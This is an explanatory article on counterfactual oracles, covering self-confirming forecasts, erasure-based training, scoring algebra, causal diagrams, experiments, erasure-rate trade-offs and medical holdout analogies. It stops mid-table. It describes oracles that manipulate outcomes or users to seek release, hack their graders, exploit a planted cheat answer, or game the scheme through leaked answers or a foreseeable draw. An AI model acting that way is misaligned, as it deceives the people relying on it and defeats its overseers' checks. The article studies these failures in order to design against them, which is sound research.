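# Counterfactual oracles: training on erased answers and using the answers that are read

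## Why a prediction might be hidden from the people who asked for it

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. A counterfactual oracle is graded only on answers that nobody has read. Occasionally, at random, its operators hide an answer from everyone until the outcome is known, then compare the answer with the outcome. The rest of the time, people read and use the answers, and the system gets no reward for them, however accurate they are.

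The rule deals with the problem that a trusted forecaster's predictions can change the outcomes they predict. Suppose a system has such a good record that banks, suppliers and newspapers all follow it, and someone asks it how likely a certain company is to go bankrupt this year. The company is sound but depends on credit. If the system gives a low probability, the lenders renew their loans and the company almost certainly survives. If it gives a high one, the lenders call in their loans, the suppliers demand cash up front, and the company goes bankrupt, which makes the forecast look accurate. A reader's reply to Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) gives a shorter example, in which an oracle announces that a company's stock will plunge by the end of the day, and the stock plunges because everyone believes the oracle.

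### Predictions that make themselves true

A hypothetical example shows what rewarding accuracy does here. Suppose the company has a 4% chance of failing if the oracle announces any figure below 30%, and a 97% chance if it announces 30% or more, because a figure that high frightens the lenders. Let p be the announced chance and f(p) the company's actual chance of failing after the announcement. An announcement is self-confirming when p = f(p). This is true only of 4% and 97%, and over many such companies either one would look perfectly accurate to anyone who checked.

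Now let the oracle pay a common kind of penalty, squared error: (1 − p)² if the company fails and p² if it survives. On average that comes to

f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))²

The second term measures the gap between the announced probability and the actual probability that results from announcing it, and it is zero at both 4% and 97%. The first term is the uncertainty that remains. A forecaster ordinarily can't change that uncertainty, but this one can, because f depends on p. The first term is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384 at 4% and 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.0291 at 97%. So the oracle does best by announcing 97% and ruining a sound company, simply because the company's ruin is slightly easier to predict than its survival.

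The number of self-confirming answers to a question depends on how people respond to the prediction. If public belief passes straight into the outcome, so that f(p) = p, every answer confirms itself. The penalty is smallest at 0% and 100%, so the oracle does best by predicting with certainty either that the company will survive or that it will fail, and both predictions score equally well. If the government instead bails out every company given a 50% or higher chance of failure, and every other company fails without a bailout, no answer confirms itself, and the best the oracle can do is a useless 50%. Real predictions can also confirm or defeat themselves. A forecast of war may set off the arms race that leads to the war, while a list of tomorrow's murderers lets the police prevent the murders.

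A real system might not do any of this. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 critique of a charity that worked on AI risk, Karnofsky argued that software normally works as a tool. Google Maps scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and tricking the driver would not help it do that. A predictor built the same way would compute a number and print it, without calculating what effect printing it would have.

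That seems right for a system that nobody retrains on the results of its own forecasts. Retraining changes this, even if the system does no planning. If the oracle starts by giving companies like this one a 40% chance of failure, 97% of them fail, so each update raises the forecast until it reaches 97%. If it starts at 10%, the forecast falls to 4% instead. Training stops changing the forecast once it matches the outcomes, and the starting forecast determines where that happens. A system that plans, comparing possible answers by how accurate each would prove, is worse because it will reach 97% from any starting point.

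*Underspecification of Oracle AI* introduces the term "consequence-blind" for an oracle that chooses its answer without considering any effect the answer has on the world. This property is desirable, but training on historical data doesn't guarantee it, because several ways of answering can fit the same data equally well.

### One round of the scheme

The remedy is to grade the oracle only where its answer could not have done anything. One round, from question to outcome, is an episode, and it runs in a fixed order:

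1. Someone puts a question. The oracle commits to an answer, which goes into a sealed store.
2. A random device makes the erasure draw. The chance that it comes up "erase" is the erasure probability, written ε.
3. If it does come up "erase", nobody sees the answer. Life goes on without it, and someone records the outcome. Only then does an automatic grader open the store, compare answer with outcome and pay the score, from which the oracle learns. This is an erased episode.
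4. If it doesn't, the people who asked see the answer and do what they like with it. The oracle receives no score and no update. This is a read episode.

With ε at 1%, a thousand questions yield about 990 answers that people can use and ten that only the grader ever sees. Those ten supply the whole training signal, meaning all the information about its errors from which the oracle learns. ("Erased" is a slightly misleading word, since the answer survives. It just never reaches a person in time to matter.)

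In an erased episode no lender hears the forecast, so the company fails with whatever chance it had anyway, say 4%. The figure in the sealed store cannot change that chance, so an answer of 97% would simply be wrong. Because the draw comes after the answer, the oracle must answer before anyone can know whether the episode will be erased. The scheme therefore rewards the oracle for estimating how likely the company would be to fail if nobody heard the forecast, a counterfactual question that isn't quite the one the lenders asked. If they read "4%" and lend more freely as a result, the true chance may drop to 2%, and the oracle's answer will be slightly too high. The designers accept that error in exchange for removing the incentive to cause a bankruptcy.

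### Where the idea came from

Users of the forum LessWrong were discussing self-fulfilling forecasts by April 2011, and by 2012 some had suggested hiding predictions at random. In March of that year, Muehlhauser (2012) argued in *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs* that oracles, with or without goals, are either unsafe or as hard to build as a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals fully match human values. A commenter on that post suggested a predictor with a quantum random number generator that would occasionally make it print only "no predictions today, run me again tomorrow". All its real predictions would describe what happens on the days when it prints that message. The commenter wasn't sure the idea was new, and it may not have been. In the thread under Karnofsky's critique, another commenter described predictions for the case where a random event discards them as a countermeasure that people had already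 proposed. That commenter also objected that the oracle would predict that, after a discarded prediction, someone will put the question to a later copy of it.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed random draws for a different reason. He wanted human supervision to take less of people's time. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, a post from Christiano's blog on AI control, starts with systems that trade assets, operate heavy machinery or fight wars. People usually discuss three arrangements for such systems: the machine acts alone, it does what a human tells it, or it acts while a human watches and can override it. Christiano adds a fourth. Each time the machine needs a human's judgement, it flips a coin weighted to come up heads perhaps 0.001% of the time. It consults the human only if the coin comes up heads, and the human can then think for hours and may answer long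 after the decision. Whichever way the coin lands, the machine predicts what the human would say if consulted and acts on that prediction.

At that rate, 5,000 machines that each need a judgement a hundred times a day would together ask a human about five questions a day, so one person could answer them all. The machines still consult a human mainly so that they have something definite to predict. As long as a machine cannot predict the coin flip, "what would the human have said?" becomes an ordinary conditional forecast of the human's answer given heads. Christiano thinks heads can become only so rare, because a weak predictor needs the examples and a human who is consulted too rarely will forget how to do the job.

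Christiano argues that if the predictor is strong, every failure is either a misprediction or a mistake that a human supervisor would also have made. A weak predictor will make errors that a person would have caught, but not because it has different preferences. In some settings this can be tested by recording the circumstances of each decision, letting people deliberate over it at length afterwards, and checking whether the machine or a person on the spot came closer to the considered verdict. The arrangement doesn't make a machine accept supervision. Christiano concedes that a flexible system trying to remove the human would have as many opportunities as before, and the predictor is one more part that can fail.

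Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, from the same blog, relates the idea to ordinary machine learning. Developers normally collect labelled examples, train a system on them and deploy it. The system may then fail because the world has changed or because it learned a pattern that held only in the examples. Christiano proposes continuing to label a small random sample of the real decisions, chosen only after the system has made them. If the system can't predict which decisions will be chosen, this formally guarantees that training cases look the same to it as other cases. He expects this to be overkill for most purposes, and would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographic random number generator for it. The method is useful as a limiting case, because if the extreme version works and is practical, a less demanding one will probably be enough.

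Stuart Armstrong, by contrast, wanted to remove the oracle's motive to manipulate its users. In 2017 he and Xavier O'Rorke described a counterfactual oracle, which chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it. The design was meant to preserve the oracle's incentive to be helpful without giving it one to talk its users into releasing it. In a forum post, Armstrong recommended the precaution as a default for oracles in general. It fails when an oracle's accuracy depends on how readers react, because somebody then has to read the answer. For that case, he suggested isolating the first reader and getting the oracle to act as though a nuclear bomb would go off before that reader could tell anyone else.

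Christiano asked whether a counterfactual oracle needs a reward, or whether a plain sequence predictor, which just continues a series of data, would work. Armstrong (2019) replied in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that it would, because the counterfactual part doesn't need a utility function. Four months later, Dai pointed out that Christiano and Armstrong had been describing much the same device, since "erasure" only means that the draw has picked the episode for training.

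Christiano's loop and Dai's version still differ in what the human may see before answering. In Christiano's loop, the machine acts on its prediction whichever way the coin falls, so a human who answers long afterwards may already have seen what the decision led to. Dai's version prevents this by keeping the oracle's output locked away until the grader needs it, though whoever produces the correct answer may look at the question. Christiano wanted a fair sample of real decisions, and random selection provides most of what that requires. Armstrong's purpose also requires hiding the output, because a leaked answer can confirm itself even when the episode was chosen at random.

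The scheme's value depends on three questions. First, what does an oracle learn from scores on answers that nobody read, and is it really the 4%? Second, what must be kept from the oracle for that lesson to hold? This includes the draw, because an oracle that could foresee it could give one answer to the grader and a different one to people. Third, does the lesson carry over to the answers that people do read? Those answers provide nearly all of an oracle's use, but they are never graded.

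## What scoring only the erased answers teaches the predictor to say

In the bankruptcy example, the answer that scores highest is 4%, the chance that the company fails when nobody hears the forecast. Proving this takes a few lines of algebra and two assumptions about what the answer can affect.

### The reward and the answer that earns most

Call the oracle's answer o and the outcome F. Let E be the event that the draw erases the episode, and let I_E be a switch that equals 1 in an erased episode and 0 in a read one. S(F, o) is the score for answering o when the outcome turns out to be F. The oracle's reward is

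R = I_E · S(F, o)

S should be a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected value is highest when the predictor reports its actual estimate. Minus the squared error, S = −(F − o)², works for averages and probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, let F be 1 if the company fails and 0 if it survives, so that the average of F is the probability of failure. Under an improper rule, the answer with the best expected score can differ from the predictor's estimate even when the answer is hidden. If the penalty were the plain distance between F and o, the expected penalty for a company with a 4% risk of failure would be 0.04(1 − o) + 0.96o = 0.04 + 0.92o, which is smallest when o is 0%.

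Write 𝔼 for an expected value. For a given answer, the expected reward is the chance of erasure times the expected score if erasure happens:

𝔼(R | o) = P(E | o) · 𝔼(S(F, o) | E, o)

The scheme is meant to simplify both factors. The draw takes no account of the answer, so P(E | o) is just ε. And in an erased episode nobody sees the answer before the outcome is in, so F has the same distribution whatever the oracle said. With the squared-error rule, that leaves

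𝔼(R | o) = −ε · [Var(F | E) + (𝔼(F | E) − o)²]

where Var(F | E) is the variance of the outcome in erased episodes. This is the same split into uncertainty and error as before, except that the oracle can no longer do anything about the uncertainty. Only the second term depends on o, and it vanishes when o = 𝔼(F | E), the average outcome given that nobody saw the answer.

So in an erased episode, an answer of 4% receives an average penalty of 0.0384, while 97% receives 0.0384 + 0.93², or about 0.90. When everyone read the forecasts, 97% received the lower average penalty.

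The erasure probability multiplies the whole expression, so it can't change which answer is best. With ε at 1%, the expected costs per question are about 0.0004 and 0.009. With ε at 50% they are about 0.019 and 0.45. Either way 97% costs more than 23 times as much. Only at exactly zero does the preference disappear, because then no answer ever earns or costs anything. (A tiny ε does mean very little training data.)

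### What the average over erased episodes means

𝔼(F | E) describes the episodes that the draw erased. Because the draw is random, this expectation also describes what would have happened in the other episodes if nobody had read the answer, just as the untreated group in a drug trial shows how the treated patients would have done without the drug. The inference would fail if an operator chose which answers to hide. An operator who withheld forecasts mainly after hearing bad rumours that were not in the oracle's data would teach the oracle a failure rate too high for companies in general.

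Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that reading the answer makes its premise false, so where beliefs affect the outcome, the answer describes the wrong world. That is a fair description of 𝔼(F | E), which is why a reader shouldn't take the number as a forecast of what will happen now.

An episode can also carry several questions, with one draw for all of them. The oracle then collects the sum of the scores:

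R = I_E · [S₁(F₁, o₁) + S₂(F₂, o₂) + …]

In an erased episode, none of the answers can affect the outcomes. Each answer therefore affects only its own score, and the oracle does best by giving 𝔼(F₁ | E), 𝔼(F₂ | E) and so on. It gains nothing by giving a worse answer to one question to make another easier.

This would fail if each answer had its own draw. Suppose one of the company's suppliers has an even chance of failing anyway and is certain to fail if the company does. Announcing 30% for the company is just enough to frighten its lenders. If the grader gets the company's forecast, that exaggeration adds (0.30 − 0.04)², or about 0.07, to the expected penalty. But if people read the company's forecast and the grader gets the supplier's, the supplier is almost sure to fail, and the expected penalty on that question drops from about 0.25 to about 0.02. With the same small ε for both draws,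 the oracle lowers its total expected penalty by ruining the company.

### The causal diagrams

A diagram gives much the same result without algebra. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) draw the question, the answer, the state of the world and the reward as separate nodes, with an arrow wherever one affects another. They prove that the system can benefit from controlling a node only if a chain of arrows leads from that node to the reward, after removing links from information that is no use for the decision.

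In the diagram of an ordinary oracle, an arrow runs from the world to the reward, since the outcome decides whether the answer was right. Another runs from the answer to the world, since people read it. The oracle therefore has both an incentive to change the outcome and a way to do it. Erasure cuts a different arrow in each kind of episode:

| | Can the answer change the outcome? | Can the outcome change the reward? |
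|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oracle | Yes | Yes |
| Read episode | Yes | No |
| Erased episode | No | Yes |

Everitt and colleagues call the two kinds of episode "read mode" and "reward mode". In read mode the reward is always 0, so no arrows lead to it. In reward mode a machine pays 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. (That payment suits questions with a single right answer. Asked about the company, the oracle would do best to answer "it will survive", which leaves out the 4%.)

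The incentive to change the outcome remains in reward mode. An oracle that could decide whether the company failed would get a perfect score, and it is prevented from doing so only because its answer can't affect the world, which the diagram shows as a missing arrow between the two. The result therefore depends on the diagram being accurate. If the answer leaks out of the sealed store, it can affect the world, and the oracle has a reason to use that influence. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such models are approximations. They mention that the right sequence of moves can make a Super Mario game run arbitrary code, an effect few people would have included in a diagram.

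The diagrams also treat each mode separately, while the oracle has to answer before the draw that decides the mode. In read mode every answer earns zero, so the oracle has no reason to manipulate people or to be accurate. Its only incentive to be accurate is the ε chance that its answer will go to the grader.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents this setup as a "twin network", a diagram with two copies of the world that share the same question and background conditions. People read the answer in the actual copy but not in the counterfactual copy, and the reward comes from the counterfactual copy. Nothing that happens in the actual world affects the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that world.

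This states the goal clearly, but nobody can observe the counterfactual copy on a day when people read the answer. The random draw gets around this by occasionally making the actual world match the counterfactual one, and the predictor is scored only then.

### A version without rewards

Armstrong's 2019 version for sequence predictors keeps the counterfactual but has no reward. The predictor has an ordered history of past observations and predictions, with a marker, e, wherever an erasure took place. To make its next prediction, it treats the history as if it ended with an e and gives its best estimate of the next observation. It does this every time, even when people go on to read the prediction.

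The setup works if, once the marker is in place, the prediction makes no difference to what comes next:

P(next observation | history, e, prediction) = P(next observation | history, e)

This is the reward version's assumption about hidden answers, written in different notation. Armstrong thinks the resulting predictions are easier to interpret than those of an ordinary sequence predictor. With the marker, the prediction is what would have been observed if nobody had seen it. An ordinary predictor's prediction has to be self-confirming to be correct, and nobody can tell which predictions are self-confirming without understanding in detail how the world reacts to them.

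He also suggests running the same predictor with and without the marker, to see how much the prediction could be manipulating the outcome. For the company, it might give 4% with the marker and 97% without. A large gap would be a useful warning. A gap of zero would be weaker evidence, because 4% is also self-confirming, and a predictor that happened to settle on it would give 4% both times even though 97% would have confirmed itself too.

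Unlike the reward version, the sequence version keeps read episodes in the history, so the predictor can learn from them. If a company survives after a published forecast of 4%, its survival is evidence about how easy credit is at the moment and could improve the next forecast. To use that evidence properly, though, the predictor has to separate the effect of the announcement from everything else that kept the company going. A system that learns only from erased episodes avoids this problem, but it discards nearly all the outcomes.

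### From the best answer to a trained predictor

Training may not produce a system that gives the answer that earns the most reward. In a forum discussion of these oracles, Christiano objected to the argument that manipulation earns no reward, so a model trying to earn reward won't manipulate. That argument applies only if training produces a model that tries to earn reward. He preferred to ask what training would select. By default, he assumed the usual method of choosing the model that has predicted best so far, using only data from erased episodes.

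A very simple learner shows how this works. Suppose the oracle keeps a single figure for companies of this type. After each erased episode it moves the figure a tenth of the way towards the outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a survival. This is gradient descent on the squared error, with one number to adjust. If the figure starts at 40%, a survival takes it down to 36% and a failure takes it up to 46%. Survivals are far more common when nobody hears the forecast, so on average the figure falls. Its expected value is about 8% after 20 erased episodes and 4.5% after 40. (A single failure still pushes it up by almost ten points, so the steps should get smaller as the data builds up.)

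The retrained forecaster described earlier, which climbed from 40% to 97%, could have used this same update rule. Erasure changes only the outcomes the rule uses.

### Paying zero or skipping the update

The 2017 design gives the oracle a reward of zero in read episodes, which may not be equivalent to leaving those episodes out of training. In a LessWrong discussion of the design, Michaël Trazzi thought the difference could be serious. With a small ε, almost every record the oracle learns from consists of a question, an answer and a zero. Trazzi argued that learning would be extremely slow, and that the zeros could be so misleading that the oracle never learned anything. When Dai asked why the operators couldn't just skip the update in read episodes, Trazzi agreed that this would solve the problem. But he still disagreed with Armstrong, whom he understood to believe that a zero reward either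 amounted to no learning or only slowed learning down.

For a system that learns by following the gradient of its reward, Armstrong's view is right. Let g be the update that a graded answer would produce. A read episode contributes nothing, so the average update per episode is

(1 − ε) · 0 + ε · 𝔼(g | E) = ε · 𝔼(g | E)

As long as the draw is independent of the answer, the average update over all episodes is ε times the average update from erased episodes alone. The zeros from the other episodes make the average update smaller but don't change its direction.

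However, the zeros can make training much noisier. Many reinforcement learning methods try slightly different answers and compare each reward with a running average, which the zeros distort. The method then makes an answer more likely in future if its reward was above the average, and less likely if it was below.

Suppose ε is 1% and the score is 1 minus the squared error. Answers close to 4% score about 0.96 on average when graded, but the running average over all episodes is only about 0.01. Almost any graded answer therefore scores far above the running average, and the system reinforces it strongly whether it was slightly too high or too low. These mistakes cancel out in the long run, but they make the variance of the updates about 29 times what it would be if the system skipped the read episodes. The system therefore needs roughly 29 times as much data for the same precision.

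The added variance depends on where zero falls on the scoring scale. If the score is minus the squared error, typical scores are already close to zero, so giving a score of zero in read episodes raises the variance by only about 5%. Adding 1 to every score from an erased episode doesn't change which answer is best, but it greatly increases the variance that the zeros add.

Trazzi's stronger claim, that the oracle might never learn, does hold for some learners. One example is a learner that keeps a table of the average reward for each answer it has given and always picks the answer with the highest average. At an ε of 1%, an answer that it has given 50 times has about a 60% chance of never having reached the grader. Suppose this has happened to the answer 4%, so that its average reward is zero, while 97% has been graded once, for a company that survived, and received a reward of 1 − 0.97²,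 or about 0.06. The table then ranks 97% above 4%. Further grading won't correct this, because 97% can never earn less than zero under this score, and the learner never goes back to 4%. If it had skipped the read episodes, it would have no record for 4%, and any reasonable method would try an answer it knew nothing about.

Skipping the update is therefore safer. It has no downside, and it works with any learning method and any zero point for the score.

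### Learning from the outcome itself

Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* restates the scheme as supervised learning, in which training moves a system's output towards the correct answer, called a label. Here the label is the recorded outcome, which is independent of the oracle's output because that output stays hidden until grading.

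Besides preventing self-confirming predictions, independent labels let the grader score answers the oracle never gave. If the outcome of an erased episode would have been the same whatever the oracle answered, the grader can use it to calculate every possible answer's score. Suppose the oracle has only ever predicted a 97% chance of failure, and a company whose forecast was erased survives. The grader can calculate that 4% would have scored far better, though the oracle has never tried it. The table-keeping learner no longer gets stuck, because it can learn an answer's score without giving that answer. The outcome of a read episode can't be used this way, because a different forecast might have led to a different outcome.

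In ordinary supervised learning, labels are usually independent of the system's answers without any special arrangement. The label on a photograph of a cat, for example, doesn't depend on the classifier's output. Everitt and colleagues expect that a system trained on such labels will, once in use, keep answering as if its answers didn't affect the outcome, even when they do.

Dai wrote that reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward by cheating, couldn't happen under these conditions if only a secure automatic grader saw the output and it computed only a simple distance. Alex Turner, another AI alignment researcher, replied that the grader is still a physical machine, so the loss it computes isn't independent of the oracle in the way a mathematical definition would be. Dai later added a note to his post saying that he had changed his mind. The algebra above has the same limit, because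 it takes S(F, o) to be the true score, while the oracle actually receives whatever score the machine reports.

### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rorke tested the idea in 2017 on a small invented market. It has 26 companies, and the oracle's task is to predict each one's profit. The oracle is a neural network with a single hidden layer of 128 units, which is tiny by any standard. If an episode is erased, a company's profit is a fixed number p. If investors read the oracle's answer, o, the profit becomes

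0.7p + 0.6o

so a high forecast attracts money and raises the profit. The network learned the erased profits. Its error on erased episodes went to zero, while its error on read episodes did not.

For a company with p = 6, the trained network answers 6. Investors read this, and the profit is 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The self-confirming answer would satisfy o = 0.7p + 0.6o, which gives o = 1.75p, or 10.5. A forecaster that updated on episodes where its answer was read would start at 6 and then announce whatever profit followed its previous answer, giving 7.8, 8.88, about 9.53, and so on towards 10.5.

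On read episodes, the oracle answers p but the profit after reading is 1.3p, so the answer is too low by 0.3p. With profits of 0 to 25 for the 26 companies, the mean squared error is about 19.1. Most of it comes from the companies with the largest profits. For p = 25, the oracle answers 25 and the profit is 32.5. More training can't reduce this error, because the network already gives exactly the answer that the scheme rewards.

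A reader who knew the formula could get the right profit by multiplying each answer by 1.3, but only if they kept the corrected figure to themselves. If all the investors acted on the corrected figure of 7.8, the profit would be 8.88, so the correction would be wrong too.

The experiment confirms that a network trained this way learns 𝔼(F | E) rather than the self-confirming value. It provides little evidence about manipulation. Each company has only one self-confirming profit, so the oracle cannot choose between a good self-confirming prediction and a harmful one. The experiment also has no noise, so an oracle rewarded for accuracy on read answers would gain nothing by making the world more predictable. It would announce 10.5, the profit would be 10.5, and the main harm would be an inflated market.

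A simulation Armstrong ran in 2019 comes closer to the dangerous case. At each step the oracle predicts a number between −5 and 5. The outcome depends partly on the number it publishes, and so does the amount of noise in the outcome. Armstrong planted a cheat by making a prediction of 2.5 perfectly accurate. The cheat stands for an answer that hacks the setup or tricks the people running it.

He compared several designs. One predicted the average of all the outcomes it had seen, without allowing for its own influence. In 1,000 runs of 10,000 steps each, it settled at 4 in 69.3% of runs. That prediction is self-confirming but very noisy, with an average squared error of 16. In the other runs it got stuck at −5, the lowest number allowed, with an error of 9. Another design tried 101 different predictions and kept the one with the smallest error. It found the cheat at 2.5 and used it from then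 on.

The counterfactual oracle had a one-in-ten chance of erasure at each step, in which case 0 was published in place of its prediction. The oracle updated its estimate only on those steps, using the same averaging method as the design that had settled at 4. Its estimate quickly settled at 1, the average outcome when the published number is 0. The cheat did not help, because 2.5 was accurate only if it was published, and on the graded steps the published number was always 0.

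When people do read the prediction of 1, Armstrong's formula gives an average outcome of 2. So the oracle's prediction is wrong when people use it, as in the experiment with the companies. But its expected squared error is then 2, half of it from noise, compared with 16 for the forecaster that had converged on a self-confirming prediction.

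## How often to erase

In theory, any erasure probability ε above zero works, because ε doesn't change which answer earns the most reward. In practice, a very small ε makes the oracle slow to learn, and a large one often leaves people without the answer they asked for. The value that best balances these two problems may still be too low for safety. If the oracle earns its intended reward in only one episode out of a hundred, a much smaller unintended reward in each of the other ninety-nine can outweigh it.

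### What a score costs

A higher ε helps most when the world changes. The simple learner from earlier moves its figure a tenth of the way towards each outcome it trains on, so after a change it needs about 20 erased episodes to close most of the gap. At 50 questions a day, that takes about 40 days if ε is 1% and four days if ε is 10%.

Those figures don't include the wait for outcomes. A forecast of whether a company will fail this year can't be scored until the year is over. A higher ε produces more scores at the end of the year but doesn't make the first one arrive sooner, so on questions that take long to resolve, the oracle always learns about the world as it was some time ago.

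A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how the costs trade off. Suppose people ask T questions. Each erasure costs c, because somebody has to manage without an answer. Each answer that people read costs them something too, because it is partly wrong, and this cost shrinks as the oracle gets more scores. With εT scored episodes, let it be k/(εT). The total is

cεT + (1 − ε)T · k/(εT) = cεT + k/ε − k

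which is smallest at

ε = √(k/(cT))

Let T be 100,000, c be 1 and k be 10, so that an answer from an oracle that has been scored only ten times is no better than no answer. The best ε is then 1%, or 1,000 erased answers. The loss is 1,000 from the erased answers and 990 from errors in the others. Ten times as many questions would need only about three times as many erasures, so the best ε is lower for an oracle that is asked more questions.

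Erasing too few answers does more harm than erasing too many. Erasing 800 fewer than the best number raises the total loss from 1,990 to 5,190, while erasing 800 more raises it only to about 2,350.

If the world changes so quickly that only the last 10,000 episodes are relevant, 10,000 replaces T in the formula and the best ε rises to about 3%. Operators who kept ε at 1% would have only about 100 relevant scores at any time, and their total loss over the 100,000 questions would be about 10,900, compared with about 6,200 at 3%.

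The cost c also varies between questions. A trader who doesn't get a stock forecast loses some profit, but a town that doesn't get a flood warning may lose lives. Operators can use a different ε for each kind of question, as long as they set it before the oracle answers. Some questions have no acceptable ε, so the oracle has to learn about them in some other way.

### Holdout sets in medicine

Medicine has a similar problem. Doctors use risk scores, calculated from patients' records, to decide whom to treat. If a score works, the patients it marks as high-risk get treatment and many of them stay well. A new score trained on those patients' records will then rate similar patients as low-risk. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) suggested picking some patients at random as a holdout set, calculating no score for them, and training the next version on their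 records alone. Patients in the holdout set lose whatever benefit the score would have brought them.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating*, worked out how large the set should be. They add the harm from leaving n patients without a score to the harm from giving everyone else an imperfect one. When the score's squared error is proportional to 1/n and the harm from imperfect scores is proportional to that error, the best n follows the same square-root rule as above, with patients in place of questions.

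They also prove that when the risks in a population drift, the total excess cost grows as the population to the power 2/3, provided the statisticians choose the holdout size well and update the score more often as the population grows. A population eight times as large has four times the excess cost, or half as much per patient. If the statisticians never update the score, or retrain it on patients whose doctors saw it, the excess cost grows at least in proportion to the population.

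Their example is ASPRE, a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. They assume that a health service updates the score every five years and sees about 400,000 pregnancies in that time. The best holdout set contains 12,684 of these pregnancies (90% confidence interval 10,811 to 14,556), so ε is about 3.2%. The risk of pre-eclampsia is 2.354% for women in the holdout set and 2.034% for women with a score, which means about 40 extra cases in the holdout set over the five years. The whole population would have roughly 1,200 fewer cases than if doctors had no score.

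Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated these figures from published summaries and synthetic data because they didn't have the original patient records. A second method, which assumes less about how quickly the score improves, gave 13,313. Any number in a wide range around either figure does almost as well, and they advise erring on the high side, for the same reason as in the simple model.

Going without a holdout set can also cause problems. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes an update to SPARRA, a Scottish score for the risk of emergency hospital admission, made when general practitioners could already see the old score and act on it. With no holdout set to train on, the developers gave each patient the higher of the old score and the retrained one. This avoids giving a high-risk patient a low score, but it tends to overstate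 risk. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, some of whom worked on the update, consider this method acceptable once but untenable in the long run.

The total cost also doesn't show which patients bear it. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of choosing the patients who go without the model's predictions. A simple random sample gives unbiased data, but the patients in it haven't consented. Choosing a whole hospital or region gives everyone there the same care, but makes care depend on where people live. Volunteers consent, but they are unlikely to be representative of other patients. An oracle's operators would face much the same choice. Chislett and colleagues note that holdout sets are not yet standard practice, so medicine offers worked calculations but little experience of using them.

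Unlike an oracle, a risk score is a fixed formula, so nobody worries that it will choose its outputs to make patients easier to predict. The medical calculation therefore includes the value of more data but no margin for a predictor that responds to unintended rewards. For an oracle, the resulting percentage is better read as a minimum for ε.

### How few outcomes are enough?

The cost model assumes that error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of scores. Research on "label-efficient prediction" covers less favourable cases. In this setting, a forecaster predicts a long series of outcomes but may look at only some of them. Its *regret* is how many more mistakes it makes than the best of N experts whose advice it can follow.

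Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004) proved that the forecaster's average regret per round can still fall towards zero even if the number of outcomes it looks at grows just slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. The regret may fall very slowly, because the logarithm only doubles between a thousand rounds and a million.

Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, give the worst case in a more useful form. For a forecaster that sees m outcomes in T rounds, there are series of outcomes on which the regret is at least

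constant · T · √(ln(N − 1)/m)

The error per round then falls only as 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many outcomes. With this rate in the cost model, and again assuming that ten scores are worth no more than no answer, the best ε rises from 1% to about 3%.

Easier problems need fewer outcomes. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019) gives a bound that shrinks when the experts' losses vary little. If the variation is a hundredth as large, the forecaster gets the same guarantee from a hundredth of the outcomes. Castro and colleagues show that when one expert is better than all the others by a margin Δ in every round, about √T/Δ² outcomes are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. The saving therefore depends heavily on the size of the margin. For 100,000 rounds, the formula gives about 1,300 outcomes if Δ is 0.5 but about 32,000 if Δ is 0.1.

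In the worst case, the forecaster does best by flipping a coin to choose which outcomes to see, regardless of what has happened so far. An erasure draw is such a coin flip. The saving in easy cases comes from a different method, where the forecaster looks more often when the experts disagree. If a weighted share x of them predict "yes", it looks at the outcome with a probability of about 4x(1 − x).

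Copying that rule for an oracle would be a mistake. Suppose the oracle's own answer o replaced x, and its loss were the squared error when graded and zero otherwise. It could then avoid ever being graded by answering 0% or 100%. Dividing each loss by the probability of seeing it, as the forecaster of Castro and colleagues does, would remove this incentive on average, but only if that probability never reached zero. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives another reason for caution. When a model's own scores determine which outcomes its developers see, retraining can end up arbitrarily far from the right solution, even if the predictions have no effect on the world.

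Operators also cannot simply make up for a low ε by training on read episodes. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) proves error bounds that get worse as predictions change the outcomes of a larger share of the sample. The changed outcomes help to estimate how people respond to predictions, but the oracle is supposed to learn a different quantity.

Some of the most encouraging bounds also rely on help that erasures don't give. In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024), the learner gets feedback only in k randomly chosen rounds out of T, and its regret is at most

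2 · min{T√(2 ln n/k), T² ln n/k²}

where n is the number of possible actions. With ten actions and 100,000 rounds, raising k from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts this limit from about 0.14 per round to less than 0.005. But each query also tells the learner the best action *before* it acts. An erased episode reveals the outcome only after the oracle has committed to an answer.

All these results concern outcomes that the forecaster's predictions don't affect, so they don't bound the errors that readers cause by reacting to an oracle's answers.

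### When something else gets into the reward

The operators mean the oracle to earn nothing in read episodes. Suppose they don't quite manage it. Users rate the answers they read, alarming forecasts get slightly better ratings, and somebody lets the ratings into the training data. Let this leak pay b times the answer, so that with b = 0.002 a forecast of 100% earns 0.002 more than a forecast of 0%. Writing μ for 𝔼(F | E), the average outcome in erased episodes, the expected reward is

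−ε[Var(F | E) + (μ − o)²] + (1 − ε)bo

and the answer that earns the most is

o = μ + (1 − ε)b/(2ε)

So the oracle's best answer is too high by (1 − ε)b/(2ε). For the company with a 4% risk of failure, this gives:

| Erasure probability | Bias in the answer | Announced risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 100% |
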